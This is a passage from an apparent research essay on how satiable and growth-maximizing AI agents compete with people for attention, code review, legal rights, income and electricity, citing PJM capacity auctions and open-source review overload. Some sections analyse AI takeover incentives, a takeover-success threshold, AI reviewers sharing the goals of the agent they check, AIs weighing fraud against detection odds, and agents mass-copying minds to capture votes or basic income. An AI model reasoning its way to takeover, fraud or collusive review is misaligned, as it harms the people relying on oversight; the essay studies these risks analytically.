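Builders can add memory factories and reservoirs within a few years, but the supply of human attention grows only as fast as the population, which is less than 1% a year. Eight billion people awake for 16 hours a day have a total of 128 billion hours of attention a day. Higher pay can move attention from one task to another but creates hardly any more of it. Attention is also rivalrous, since a doctor can't spend the same hour on two patients.

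The economist Herbert Simon described the scarcity of attention in a 1971 essay, quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Information uses up its recipients' attention, he wrote, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He added that most of the burden of information falls on the people who receive it. AI has made text much cheaper to write, but a person still takes about as long to read it.

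AI systems could produce more text than people have time to read. Suppose a server with eight GPUs writes 10,000 tokens a second, or about 450,000 words a minute. At 240 words a minute, about 2,800 people would have to read through all their waking hours to keep up with it. About 2.8 million such servers could write as much as all of humanity could read. At 10 kilowatts each, they would draw 28 gigawatts, about half the power data centres used in 2025. Most of that text would go to other machines or to nobody, but even a small part of it could fill the time people have for reading.

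### Which agents need attention

Advertisers and entertainers compete for people's attention. A growth-maximizing AI would compete with them as long as selling to people was a good way to get resources. If it could earn more by selling to other machines, or could mine its own metal, it would no longer need an audience.

A satiable AI may need hardly any human attention. An automatic grader can give it a high score, and a technician can maintain its stored weights in a few minutes a year. An AI that wants conversation is an exception, because each hour of conversation takes an hour of somebody's time. People also need attention from one another, most obviously when they are very young or ill, and an AI that entertains people can reduce the time they have for this. For example, a woman who spends her evenings on an AI's entertainment may call her father less often.

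Reviewers and overseers use their attention to check work before anyone relies on it. An AI can use up this attention without wanting it, much as the data centre in the earlier example ruined the fishing without taking any fish. A growth-maximizing AI would usually prefer approval without review, but the people who depend on the work need someone to read it.

The pool of potential reviewers for a piece of work is much smaller than its potential audience, because very few people are qualified to check it. Training can enlarge that pool over several years. Until then, the general public's spare time cannot help a project that needs another cryptographer.

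### What happened to reviewers at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) each engineer got merged, or accepted, per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

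The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

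The company also had more developers by then, and its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The table applies the study's percentages to a starting count of 100 pull requests.

| | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
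| Reviewed by at least one human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a human | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |

Human review therefore grew in total, but far too slowly to keep up. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if the supply of careful attention is nearly fixed. The company used software to cover much of the gap, and the share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

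There was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. But the merge rate could have held steady because reviewers became more lenient, and neither measure would detect code that works today but is hard to maintain next year. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, because it had many new projects and no limit on its developers' AI budgets. The results are decent evidence that reviewers can skim for a while without disaster, but not that careful reading was unnecessary.

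Other data suggest that the decline in reading is uneven. In the 224 organizations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people other than the author kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very prolific people may account for most of it. Merge speed is a poor guide to attention. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by humans working with AI were closed without any explicit review.

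### Open-source projects that limited submissions

Companies pay their reviewers for the extra work, but open-source projects depend largely on volunteers, and strangers can send them as much code as they like. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers (the people who run the projects). Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the pull requests they received were low-quality or AI-generated. The largest projects reported the worst problem, despite having more people.

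Good submissions can also overload the people who review them. Curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. RedMonk, an analyst firm, reports that the project paid out $86,000 over six years, then ended the scheme because of worthless AI-written reports. A few months later, the worthless reports had almost stopped. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15 to 16% of reports now identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI, and that many of the rest described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. By May there was more than one a day, and they were long and detailed. Stenberg said he was working more than he ever had and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours (quoted in Willison, 2026).

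At those rates, curl's maintainers have to read six or seven reports to find one vulnerability. Better AI could raise the share of reports that identify real vulnerabilities, but each vulnerability takes further work to fix.

The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July except from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). He wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that they felt relief within days and went back to reviewing features and working on neglected code. Nobody bought a support contract to get around the pause. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause.

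Other projects have introduced permanent limits:

- Godot, a game engine, banned autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code in July 2026, and requires a human to approve every change. Hackaday's *Godot's New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* (2026) notes that its reviewers found it demoralizing to give advice to people who had no interest in learning from it.
- The founder of tldraw, a drawing tool, wrote a script that closes every pull request from outside the project. GitHub, the site that hosts most such projects, has since let maintainers restrict who may submit pull requests or switch them off entirely, according to LeadDev.
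- Open Source Says No, an online catalogue, listed 22 projects in November 2026 that ban AI-generated contributions.

Publishers have done the same. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions for a few weeks in early 2023 after receiving a large number of machine-written stories.

Having small needs does little to protect an agent from these limits. A project that closes to outsiders shuts out someone who wanted to send one careful correction a year as well as someone who wanted to send a thousand. The occasional contributor may lose more, because the frequent one can move on to another project. Maintainers often make exceptions for contributors they know, which helps a satiable AI with a long record of good work but not a new one. Familiarity is also an imperfect test. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that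 in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious code came from accounts that were already trusted. He argues that projects lack the capacity to review contributions.

### How far AI reviewers help

AI reviewers can supply some of that capacity. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help check incoming submissions, and AI users said it cut their review time by more than 40% and their coding time by roughly half. If everyone used the time saved to write twice as much code, reviewers would have twice as many changes to read at 60% of the time each, so their workload would still rise by about 20%.

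Simon proposed that a system saves attention only if it absorbs more information than it passes on. An AI reviewer that reads 500 lines and reports one serious fault meets this test, but one that posts a dozen doubtful remarks on a ten-line change fails it, because a person has to read the remarks as well as the change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

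Suppose an AI reviewer handles 90% of changes on its own and sends the difficult 10% to humans. The same humans can then deal with ten times as many changes. If pull requests kept growing at the rate the company saw, they would use up that gain in less than two and a half years. The AI would then have to handle 99% alone to provide the same relief again, and at each step people would know less about what they were approving.

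An AI reviewer is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the human reviewers or the AI whose work it checks. If a human and an AI reviewer each independently miss 20% of faults, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same faults, 20% still get through. An AI reviewer with the same weights as the AI it checks is especially likely to share its blind spots. If those weights belong to a growth-maximizing agent, the reviewer may also share its goals.

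A satiable AI might be a better reviewer, since it would have little to gain from letting a bad change through. Checking that it really was satiable would also take expert attention, but much less than reading every change, and the result might hold as long as the weights stayed the same.

### Which legal rights are rivalrous

Legal standing means that a court recognizes someone as able to hold rights and enforce them. Much of it isn't rivalrous. If a country lets a new group own property, everyone else keeps the same right, although the new owners may outbid them for a particular house. The right to make contracts is similar.

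Votes are different because each new voter reduces everyone else's influence. If 80 billion digital minds joined an electorate of eight billion people, humans would have 9% of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such a majority would control transfer payments and the property system, so agents that had only the vote could use it to change who owns property.

The right to sue is also shared, though less obviously, because lawsuits take up court time, which is largely the attention of judges. Imagine a court that can hear 10,000 cases a year and serves a million people, one in 100 of whom sues each year. If ten million AI agents gained the right to sue and one in 100,000 used it each year, the court would have only 100 extra cases. If they sued as often as people do, it would have 100,000 extra. Satiable AIs that mainly needed the right as a safeguard might sue as rarely as in the first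 case. Growth-maximizing AIs would sue whenever they expected to profit, which could be often because an AI can draft a lawsuit for almost nothing.

Free speech is another right that requires no material resources to grant but can use up a great deal of attention. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests adapting the right for AIs with superhuman abilities, just as campaign finance laws may restrict the political speech of billionaires and corporations.

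Governments can grant some of these rights without the others. Companies can own property, sign contracts and sue, but they generally can't vote or draw a pension.

### The basic-income problem

Many people propose a universal basic income, funded by taxes, for a future in which AI has replaced most human work. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a scheme could fail quickly if digital minds had an equal claim to the income.

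Suppose a government fund pays out $10 trillion a year. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is $1,250 each, or a little over $3 a day. If 80 billion digital minds also receive equal shares, the payment falls to about $114 a year, or 31 cents a day. Restoring it to $1,250 would require $110 trillion a year, which is close to the world economy's entire yearly output.

On the earlier figures, keeping one copy of a trillion-weight model on a hard drive costs about $66 a year. If a stored copy counted as a claimant, anyone who controlled it could collect $114, spend $66 and keep $48. Making more copies would be profitable until the payment fell to $66, at which point there would be about 150 billion claimants. If only running minds qualified and the cheapest cost $180 a year, copying would stop at around 56 billion claimants. In both cases, everyone's payment would settle at the yearly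 cost of the cheapest qualifying mind, which is too little for a person to live on.

Even if each mind is satiable, copying alone makes their combined claims "effectively insatiable", as Shulman and Bostrom put it. A growth-maximizing agent could exploit this by creating billions of satiable minds and collecting their payments, or by designing them to vote in line with its goals.

Paying people according to need would not solve the problem. If the aim is to provide as many years of life as possible, a dollar buys much more for digital minds than for humans. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human.

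They see two solutions, which a government could combine. It could favour humans over digital minds with equal moral status and greater need, or it could limit how fast digital minds reproduce. They are wary of the first, which they compare to doctrines once used to justify oppression. They are more sympathetic to the second, and suggest that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably regulate the machine. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to support each child, or apply for one of a fixed number of permits. At an illustrative return of 3% a year, a bond of $6,000 would support the $180-a-year mind indefinitely, while a human living on $3 a day would need a bond of $36,500.

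Votes could work in a similar way. Someone who made a thousand copies of themselves might have to share one vote with them. This would require a definition of a copy, and a growth-maximizing agent would have an incentive to make minds just different enough to count separately. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society will have to either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote.

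### The case for property and contract rights

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that some rights for AI would make humans safer. They consider AIs that are about as capable as humans, make long-term plans and want things humans don't. By default, each side has a reason to attack first. Humans might shut the AI down or retrain it, and the AI might try to disempower humans before they do.

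This is a prisoner's dilemma, as some made-up payoffs illustrate. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better by one point whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1 instead of 3.

Salib and Goldstein think that the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages would change this by making trade possible. If trade added 5 points over the years to what each side gains from peace, peace would be worth 8 points to each, compared with 4 for a surprise attack. Neither side would want to attack a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected an attack, so the rights don't guarantee peace, but they make it stable once both sides expect it. They think a bare right not to be harmed, like the one animals have, would do little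 because it wouldn't make trade possible.

The argument is especially strong for a satiable AI. Under Redwood Research's rule, an AI with modest wants that was 80% confident of being paid would attempt a takeover only if it had at least a 79% chance of success. If being able to sue for its payment raised its confidence to 95%, that threshold would rise to 94%.

Courts would also find it much easier to deter a satiable AI. Suppose an agent could commit a fraud that would double its wealth if it worked, but would lose everything if it was caught, as in the double-or-nothing bet from the first section. The simplest growth-maximizing agent will commit the fraud unless its chance of getting caught is at least 50%. The satiable agent with the flattening curve will refuse if the chance is above 27% when it has 100 dollars, and above 0.7% when it has 500 dollars. Property makes the satiable agent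 more law-abiding because it then has something to lose, but the growth-maximizing agent would accept the same odds at any level of wealth.

### The objection that AI owners would outcompete humans

A growth-maximizing agent with property rights might not need to break the law to gain a large share of the world's wealth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such AIs start with 0.1% of the world's wealth, reinvest everything and earn 20% a year, while human wealth grows by 3%. The AIs would have 1% of all wealth after 15 years and half after about 45, without stealing anything and buying land and shares only from willing sellers. Humans would also be richer than before, but they would be bidding against owners who never stop buying. People who kept property of their own would have some protection if prices rose.

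Defenders of AI rights can reply that an AI without rights can get what it wants only through theft, fraud or revolt. For an AI of roughly human ability, these are riskier than honest trade. This is a good reply while humans can still punish crimes and have something to sell. It weakens as AIs grow richer and more capable, and by then the rights may be very hard to take back.

A cap on holdings would address part of the objection. The satiable agent with the flattening curve is nearly content with about 460 dollars, so a limit of 1,000 dollars per AI would barely affect it. A growth-maximizing AI would need a million separate identities to hold a billion dollars. The cap would therefore depend on the government's ability to tell one agent from many, as do the rules on basic income and voting.

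### Laws that deny AI personhood

Lawmakers have so far mostly moved to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that rules out personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids state bodies to grant or recognize it. House Bill 469, which an Ohio legislator introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or managing a company.

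Laws like these settle the basic-income and voting problems, since an AI that isn't a person can't claim a payment or cast a vote. They do less to restrain growth, because a company can still own data centres and buy land on the advice of a growth-maximizing AI, with a human signing the papers. The Ohio bill's ban on AI managers wouldn't prevent this if the human manager approved whatever the AI suggested, as the overloaded reviewers approved code without comment.

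A satiable AI that wants something for itself may lose the most. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights, but no model could sue if the company deleted them. A human trustee might be able to. Every American state lets people leave money in trust for a pet, which also lacks legal personhood, and a court can make the trustee spend the money on the animal. Many states have laws on trusts without a human beneficiary, and a developer could try to use them to set up a similar trust for a model's weights. Those trusts often expire after 21 years, so one could pay for storing the weights for a time but could not guarantee permanent storage.

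## Does a small, fixed need protect its owner?

A trust that pays to store a model's weights will run out of money early if storage gets more expensive than its founder expected, even if the model needs only three hard drives. The small need keeps the initial bill low, but the bill still rises with the price of storage, which is affected by everyone who buys from the same supply.

### Why small buyers pay the same price as large ones

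As in the firewood example in the first section, a small buyer pays the same price per unit as everyone else, because a seller has little reason to sell to one buyer for less than another will pay.

The following model has invented numbers. Small users need 10 units of some input whatever its price, p. A growing buyer demands 90/p units, which means that it always spends exactly 90. Suppliers offer 100·p^e units, where e is the supply elasticity. The price settles where demand equals supply:

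10 + 90/p = 100·p^e

At a price of 1, both sides equal 100 for any value of e. The small users pay 10 in total, and the growing buyer gets 90 units. If the growing buyer then has twice as much to spend, its demand doubles to 180/p.

| Supply elasticity | New price | Units the growing buyer gets | Small users' bill for 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (supply can't grow) | 2.00 | 90 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.76 | 102 | 17.6 |
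| 2 | 1.24 | 145 | 12.4 |

The price rises by 76% if the elasticity of supply, e, is 0.2 and by 24% if e is 2. The small users buy no more than before, but their bill grows by the same percentage as the price. If they have only 15 to spend, they can still afford the 10 units they need when e is 2, but only 8.5 units when e is 0.2.

In the top row, the growing buyer spends twice as much and gets nothing extra. The suppliers receive all of its added spending, plus the extra 10 that the small users pay.

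Continued growth makes this much worse. After the growing buyer's budget doubles ten times, the price is about 300 times its starting level if e is 0.2, and almost ten times if e is 2. Reducing the need from ten units to one would hardly change either result, because the small users have almost no effect on the price.

A market's supply elasticity can be low this year and high over ten years because suppliers need time to build. The price would then jump to about 1.76 and drift down towards 1.24, and small users with enough savings could get through the expensive years. But if the growing buyer's budget doubles again before the new supply arrives, the price may never come down.

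### How the PJM capacity auction works

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Data centres have been joining this grid faster than anyone has built power plants for it, so its prices are a good check on the model.

Customers in PJM pay for electricity and also for power plants to be available when demand is highest. PJM buys this availability, called capacity, at auction, normally three years ahead. It first forecasts peak demand for a year starting in June and adds a reserve large enough that it expects a shortage on only one day in ten years. Power plant owners then offer capacity at a price, as do customers willing to cut their use when supply is short.

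PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and works upwards until more capacity would cost more than its rules allow it to pay. Every accepted seller receives the price at that point. A plant that would have stayed available for $20 a day per megawatt receives the same $325 as a plant that needed the full amount. Companies that supply homes and businesses pay the sellers and recover the cost from their customers.

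The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The forecasts and the estimates in the last two columns come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) and the *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), both by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total charges, billions | Data centres in the forecast, megawatts | Charges caused by data centres, billions |
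|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 | 7,927 | $9.3 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 | 11,993 | $7.3 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 | 17,071 | $6.5 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 | 21,470 | $6.3 |

The last row is from the auction of July 2026. PJM scheduled the next one for December 9 to 15.

A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak and never changes its habits would pay about $32 a year for capacity at $28.92 per megawatt-day and about $356 at $325, ignoring the reserve and any contracts its supplier has. These illustrative figures are about the right size. When the price rose to $269.92 in June 2025, this household would have paid $22 a month more. New Jersey's utility board called capacity prices "the main driver" of that month's increases of $22.67 to $28.02 in monthly bills, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who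 Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*.

### How much of the increase comes from data centres

Monitoring Analytics estimates how much data centres add to total auction charges by recalculating each auction without them in the demand forecast and leaving everything else unchanged. The difference was $6.3 billion for the July auction, or 38.2% of all charges, and $29.4 billion over four auctions, or 46.2%.

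Data centres make up a much smaller share of demand than of these charges. PJM's figures imply a forecast peak of about 166,000 megawatts for 2028/29, of which data centres are 13%. If data centres pay in proportion to their demand, they cover about $2.1 billion of the $6.3 billion, and everyone else pays the other $4.2 billion for capacity they would have needed anyway. That raises everyone else's bill by roughly 40%, the same problem small users face in the model.

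These totals overstate what customers pay, because customers who own power plants or have private contracts don't pay the auction price on the demand those plants or contracts cover (PJM, 2026).

The estimates also assume that power companies would have offered the same plants at the same prices if data centres had never come. That is reasonable for a single auction but less so over many years, because owners might have closed more plants if demand had stayed flat. Monitoring Analytics partly accepts this. In a passage that RTO Insider quotes, it says supply might have become tight eventually, but slowly enough for the market to react.

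Much of the data-centre demand doesn't exist yet. About three quarters of the 21,470 megawatts is growth beyond PJM's basic forecast, and developers have cancelled some major projects, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Households may therefore pay more because of data centres that never operate.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on PJM itself. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations could be largely right. Where supply barely responds to price, a modest increase in demand or a modest error in calculating the reserve causes a large price rise. For the same reason, the two estimates can overlap, and adding them would count some of the cost twice.

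An elevenfold rise in the price of capacity can be bearable if capacity was a small part of the electricity bill to begin with. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, including transmission, and capacity was 17% of that. Monitoring Analytics calculates that the cost would have been $103.40, about a tenth less, without data centres' effect on capacity charges. This difference leaves out whatever data centres added to the cost of fuel and transmission.

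### What the price cap did

In the table, the charges caused by data centres fall as their demand rises, mostly because PJM capped the price after the first big jump, in coordination with the states' governors and the federal regulator. Once the price reaches the cap, more data centres can't push it higher. The last two auctions ended at the cap, which was $325 in July.

PJM also simulated the July auction without a cap. In the simulation, the price was $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in the zone around Chicago. Customers would have paid $13.3 billion more in total, and PJM would have bought only 77 more megawatts, an increase of less than 0.1%.

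The simulation reuses the offers that companies actually made, and they might have offered more capacity if they had expected a higher price. They probably wouldn't have offered much more, because PJM held the auction only 23 months before the delivery year, too late to build most new power plants. New plants and upgrades supplied 525 megawatts, under 0.4% of what PJM bought, although prices had been high for three auctions in a row. We would expect such a small response when the supply elasticity is close to zero.

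Over a longer period, a cap can discourage construction, as PJM acknowledges. Investors already have other reasons to hesitate. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, mentions uncertainty about how many data centres will arrive and which market rules PJM will change. S&P Global (2026) counts about 14 gigawatts of planned additions by 2030, while peak demand is expected to grow by almost 29 gigawatts.

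The July auction ended 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, with a reserve of 14.7% instead of the 20% target. PJM will have less spare capacity if a heat wave arrives while several plants are broken, though blackouts aren't certain. Customers save money under the cap but take on a higher risk of losing power, and households with small needs share that risk.

### When a large new buyer lowers the price

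Growth in electricity use has also made power cheaper in some places, because part of the bill doesn't depend on the marginal price. Regulators usually let a utility divide the total cost of its power lines among its customers, so a new customer who uses spare capacity on those lines reduces the share the others pay.

Suppose a utility has to recover $60 million a year for its network and sells a million megawatt-hours. It charges $60 per megawatt-hour for the network and $40 for the power itself, so the price is $100. If a data centre then increases sales by half without needing new lines, the network charge falls to $40 and the price to $80. Other customers pay less than before as long as the data centre raises the cost of power by less than $20 per megawatt-hour, or 50%.

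In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, compared American states and found that average retail electricity prices tended to rise less in the states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. In some of those states, prices fell after adjusting for inflation. In a study commissioned by Amazon, the consultancy E3 found that the company's data centres paid their utilities more than it cost to serve them.

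These findings don't contradict the PJM figures. The comparison of states ends before the high capacity prices reached customers in June 2025, and it covers several years in which many grids had spare capacity. The average rate across all customers can also fall because large users, who pay lower rates, take a larger share of the power, even if no household's rate falls. In PJM, electricity use grew by 2.5% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while transmission costs per megawatt-hour rose by 5.6%, so whatever the new customers contributed was less than the growth in the network's costs.

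A growing neighbour helps small users while there is spare capacity, but hurts them once someone has to build more. A growth-maximizing buyer will eventually use up the spare capacity, because it keeps buying past the point where everyone benefits.

### Whether income keeps up

Higher prices don't harm an agent whose income rises just as fast. In the model with e at 0.2, small users are no worse off if they earn 76% more. They can also be harmed even at a constant price if their income falls. Most people's income comes from work, so their safety depends on what their work is worth once AI systems can do it.

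*If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay by the economist Robin Hanson about software copies of human minds, describes how wages could collapse. Training a worker takes years, but once one is trained, making more copies requires only hardware. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, someone can make money by running another. Each new copy competes for the same jobs, so the wage falls until it barely covers the cost of running the cheapest copy. People doing that work have to accept the same pay for the same result.

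The server in the needs list costs $89,000 a year, or about $10 an hour if it runs nonstop. If an AI needs the whole server and works as fast as a person, people can compete with it at any wage below $10 an hour. If it works 30 times as fast, an employer would pay at most 34 cents for an hour of a person's work. Eight hours at that rate come to $2.71, which is below the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day.

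Comparative advantage guarantees that people can earn something, but not that they can earn enough to live on. Economists often cite it to argue that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. AI's time is limited, so its owners do best to use it where its lead is greatest and leave other work to people. But someone whose work is worth two dollars a day can find a job at that wage and still not be able to buy enough food.

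A better reply is that the argument holds only if AI does practically all valuable work. Wages have risen for two centuries even as machines took over tasks, because people moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, and cheap machinery often made those tasks more valuable. If some necessary work still needed people, or customers insisted on a human nurse, wages could keep rising. Expensive hardware would also support wages for a while. If a shortage doubled the price of running the server, people could ask for twice as much and still compete, so a growth-maximizing agent that buys up chips may support human wages until chip production catches up with demand.

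AI could make food cheaper by improving farming. But food requires land, and if growth-maximizing agents want that land for solar panels, food prices could rise while wages fall.

A satiable AI that has to earn its own running costs is in a similar position. Competition leaves it with just enough to cover them, which might satisfy it. But if a newer model can do the same work with half the electricity, the wage falls to half the older model's running costs. If energy use per task keeps falling as fast as it has recently, this could happen within months of the older model's release. Unlike a person, the older model can't get by on less without changing its weights or hardware.

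### What happened to working horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whose labour became worth less than the cost of keeping them. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after railways arrived. Railways had increased the demand for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. Later engines could also do the short trips and the ploughing, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million in 1960.

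Clark observes that there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. A horse ate about as much as before, and feed had not become scarce, with grain prices in the 1920s well below their wartime peak. The horses' needs were small, fixed and fairly cheap to meet, but their owners stopped meeting them once a tractor did the work for less.

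The number of horses grew for decades before it fell, because horses benefited from machinery while it replaced only part of their work. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that human workers will keep benefiting.

Unlike people, horses couldn't own property or vote for pensions, so they had no income once their work lost its value. Much of the fall in their numbers happened because people bred fewer of them, whereas people who lose their jobs remain in the population. Horses in America have since recovered to more than six million, mostly because people enjoy riding them. Affection can sustain those whose work is no longer needed, as it did for GPT-4o when its subscribers asked for it back, but it tends to reach only a small part of the original population.

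### Four ways to protect a small user

The table returns to the model with e at 0.2. The growing buyer's budget has doubled, and the small users still need 10 units.

| Protection | Units the small users get | What they pay | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 17.6 | Their income falls behind |
| Owning a supply of 10 units | 10 | Upkeep only | They have to sell it, or lose it |
| A long contract at the old price | 10 | 10 | It ends |
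| A price cap of 1, with equal cuts for all | 5.3 | 5.3 | There isn't enough to go round |
| A price cap of 1, with small users first | 10 | 10 | The authority changes the order |
| The growing buyer supplies its own growth | 10 | 10 | Both buy equipment from the same factories |

Owning the supply is the most complete protection against prices. If small users own plants that produce the 10 units they need, they don't have to buy any, whether the price is 1.76 or 300. Some utilities in PJM supplied 10,864 megawatts of their own capacity outside the July auction, so the auction price didn't affect what that capacity cost them. Owners who produce more than they need gain when the price rises.

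The supply can be hard to acquire and keep. Someone with no savings can't buy a power plant or a farm, and both cost more once electricity and food prices have risen. Property taxes often rise with the property's value, so a family can lose its land when demand from others pushes the tax above what the family can pay. Owners also have to replace worn-out equipment at current prices. An AI would also need the legal rights discussed in the previous section, or a human to hold the property for it.

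A long contract is easier to get. In June 2026, PJM began matching large customers with generators for contracts that often last ten years or more. But a contract only postpones the price rise. If the growing buyer's budget doubled five times during a ten-year contract, small users would have to renew at about 17 times the old price. Sellers may also want part of the money in advance, as memory makers do. And as the market price rises, a supplier gains more by breaking the contract, so small users need a court that will enforce it.

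A price cap has to come with a rule about who gets less than they want. With a cap of 1 in the model, buyers want 190 units and suppliers offer 100. If everyone takes the same percentage cut, the small users get just over half of what they need, which could be worse for them than paying the higher price. If the rule puts small users first, they get all 10 units they need and the growing buyer gets the remaining 90, as it did before its budget doubled. Under PJM's "Connect and Manage" plan, a mild rule of this kind, large new customers could join the grid but would have to cut their use when power is short.

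### Texas stops the queue

Texas took a more drastic step in August 2026, when it paused grid approvals for data centres. By the end of 2025, large users, most of them data centres, had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts to the state's main grid, which had never supplied more than about 85 at once. Many of those requests were speculative, since a developer may apply in several places for a single project. A 2025 state law already allowed the grid operator to cut off large new users in an emergency.

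A pause on new grid connections rations electricity by rule, regardless of what applicants are willing to pay. It is excellent protection for a household that already has a connection. Data centres that haven't joined the grid can't raise the household's electricity price, and the household doesn't have to sign, buy or understand anything.

The rule favours whoever arrived first, regardless of how much they need. A growth-maximizing AI with data centres already on the grid can keep running them and may benefit, since its new rivals have to wait. A satiable AI that needs one small new site also has to wait if the pause covers sites of that size. A developer who can't wait might build gas-fired generators beside the data centre or choose another state, which shifts the demand to the gas supply or to that state's grid. Texas must still decide eventually whom to connect, and the pause itself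 adds no power plants. Its main use is to give the state time to build supply or write better rules.

### Making large users bring their own supply

If the growing buyer has to build whatever it needs beyond its original 90 units, the price in the shared market stays at 1, so small users don't need savings or contracts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this pledge under PJM's current rules, because data centres buy capacity in the same auction as everyone else.

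In *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), his company, Monitoring Analytics, proposes taking new data centres out of that auction instead. Each would sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant in its own part of the grid, or buy capacity from new plants in a separate auction. A data centre that did neither would have to accept power cuts when the grid was short of power.

Much of the proposal is meant to stop large users from relabelling old supply as new. Upgrades to existing plants don't count, nor do recently closed plants that reopen. The new plant's output has to match the data centre's use hour by hour, so a solar farm alone wouldn't qualify, but one with batteries could. The auction would cover every data centre of 5 megawatts or more, a low threshold meant to keep developers from splitting a large site into small ones.

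The contracts also leave the two companies to bear the loss if the forecast is wrong, for example if one builds a power plant for a data centre that never opens. In PJM's ordinary auction, customers with no connection to the project would pay part of that loss.

PJM chose a different plan, a one-time purchase of up to 6,831 megawatts of new capacity on terms of up to 15 years. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission accepted much of the design in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, partly because PJM hadn't shown that its way of dividing the cost among local areas was fair. If PJM bought the full amount at its price limit of $555 per megawatt-day, it would cost about $1.4 billion a year before subtracting any revenue from the new plants. If that cost were spread across all customers in an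 area, households that had added no demand would again pay part of it.

Even the stricter proposal separates only the electricity, because the new plants still need turbines and transformers from the factories that supply everyone else. The rule protects small users best when large users have to order their supply years ahead, because that gives manufacturers time to expand.

These protections work at different speeds, so it makes sense to combine them. A state can impose a pause or a priority rule within weeks, but building power plants or saving enough to buy a share of the supply takes years. Without legal rights, a satiable AI can use very few of these protections by itself, so for now it depends on a company that buys electricity and chips in the same markets as everyone else.

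## Would a far stronger agent leave a small share alone?

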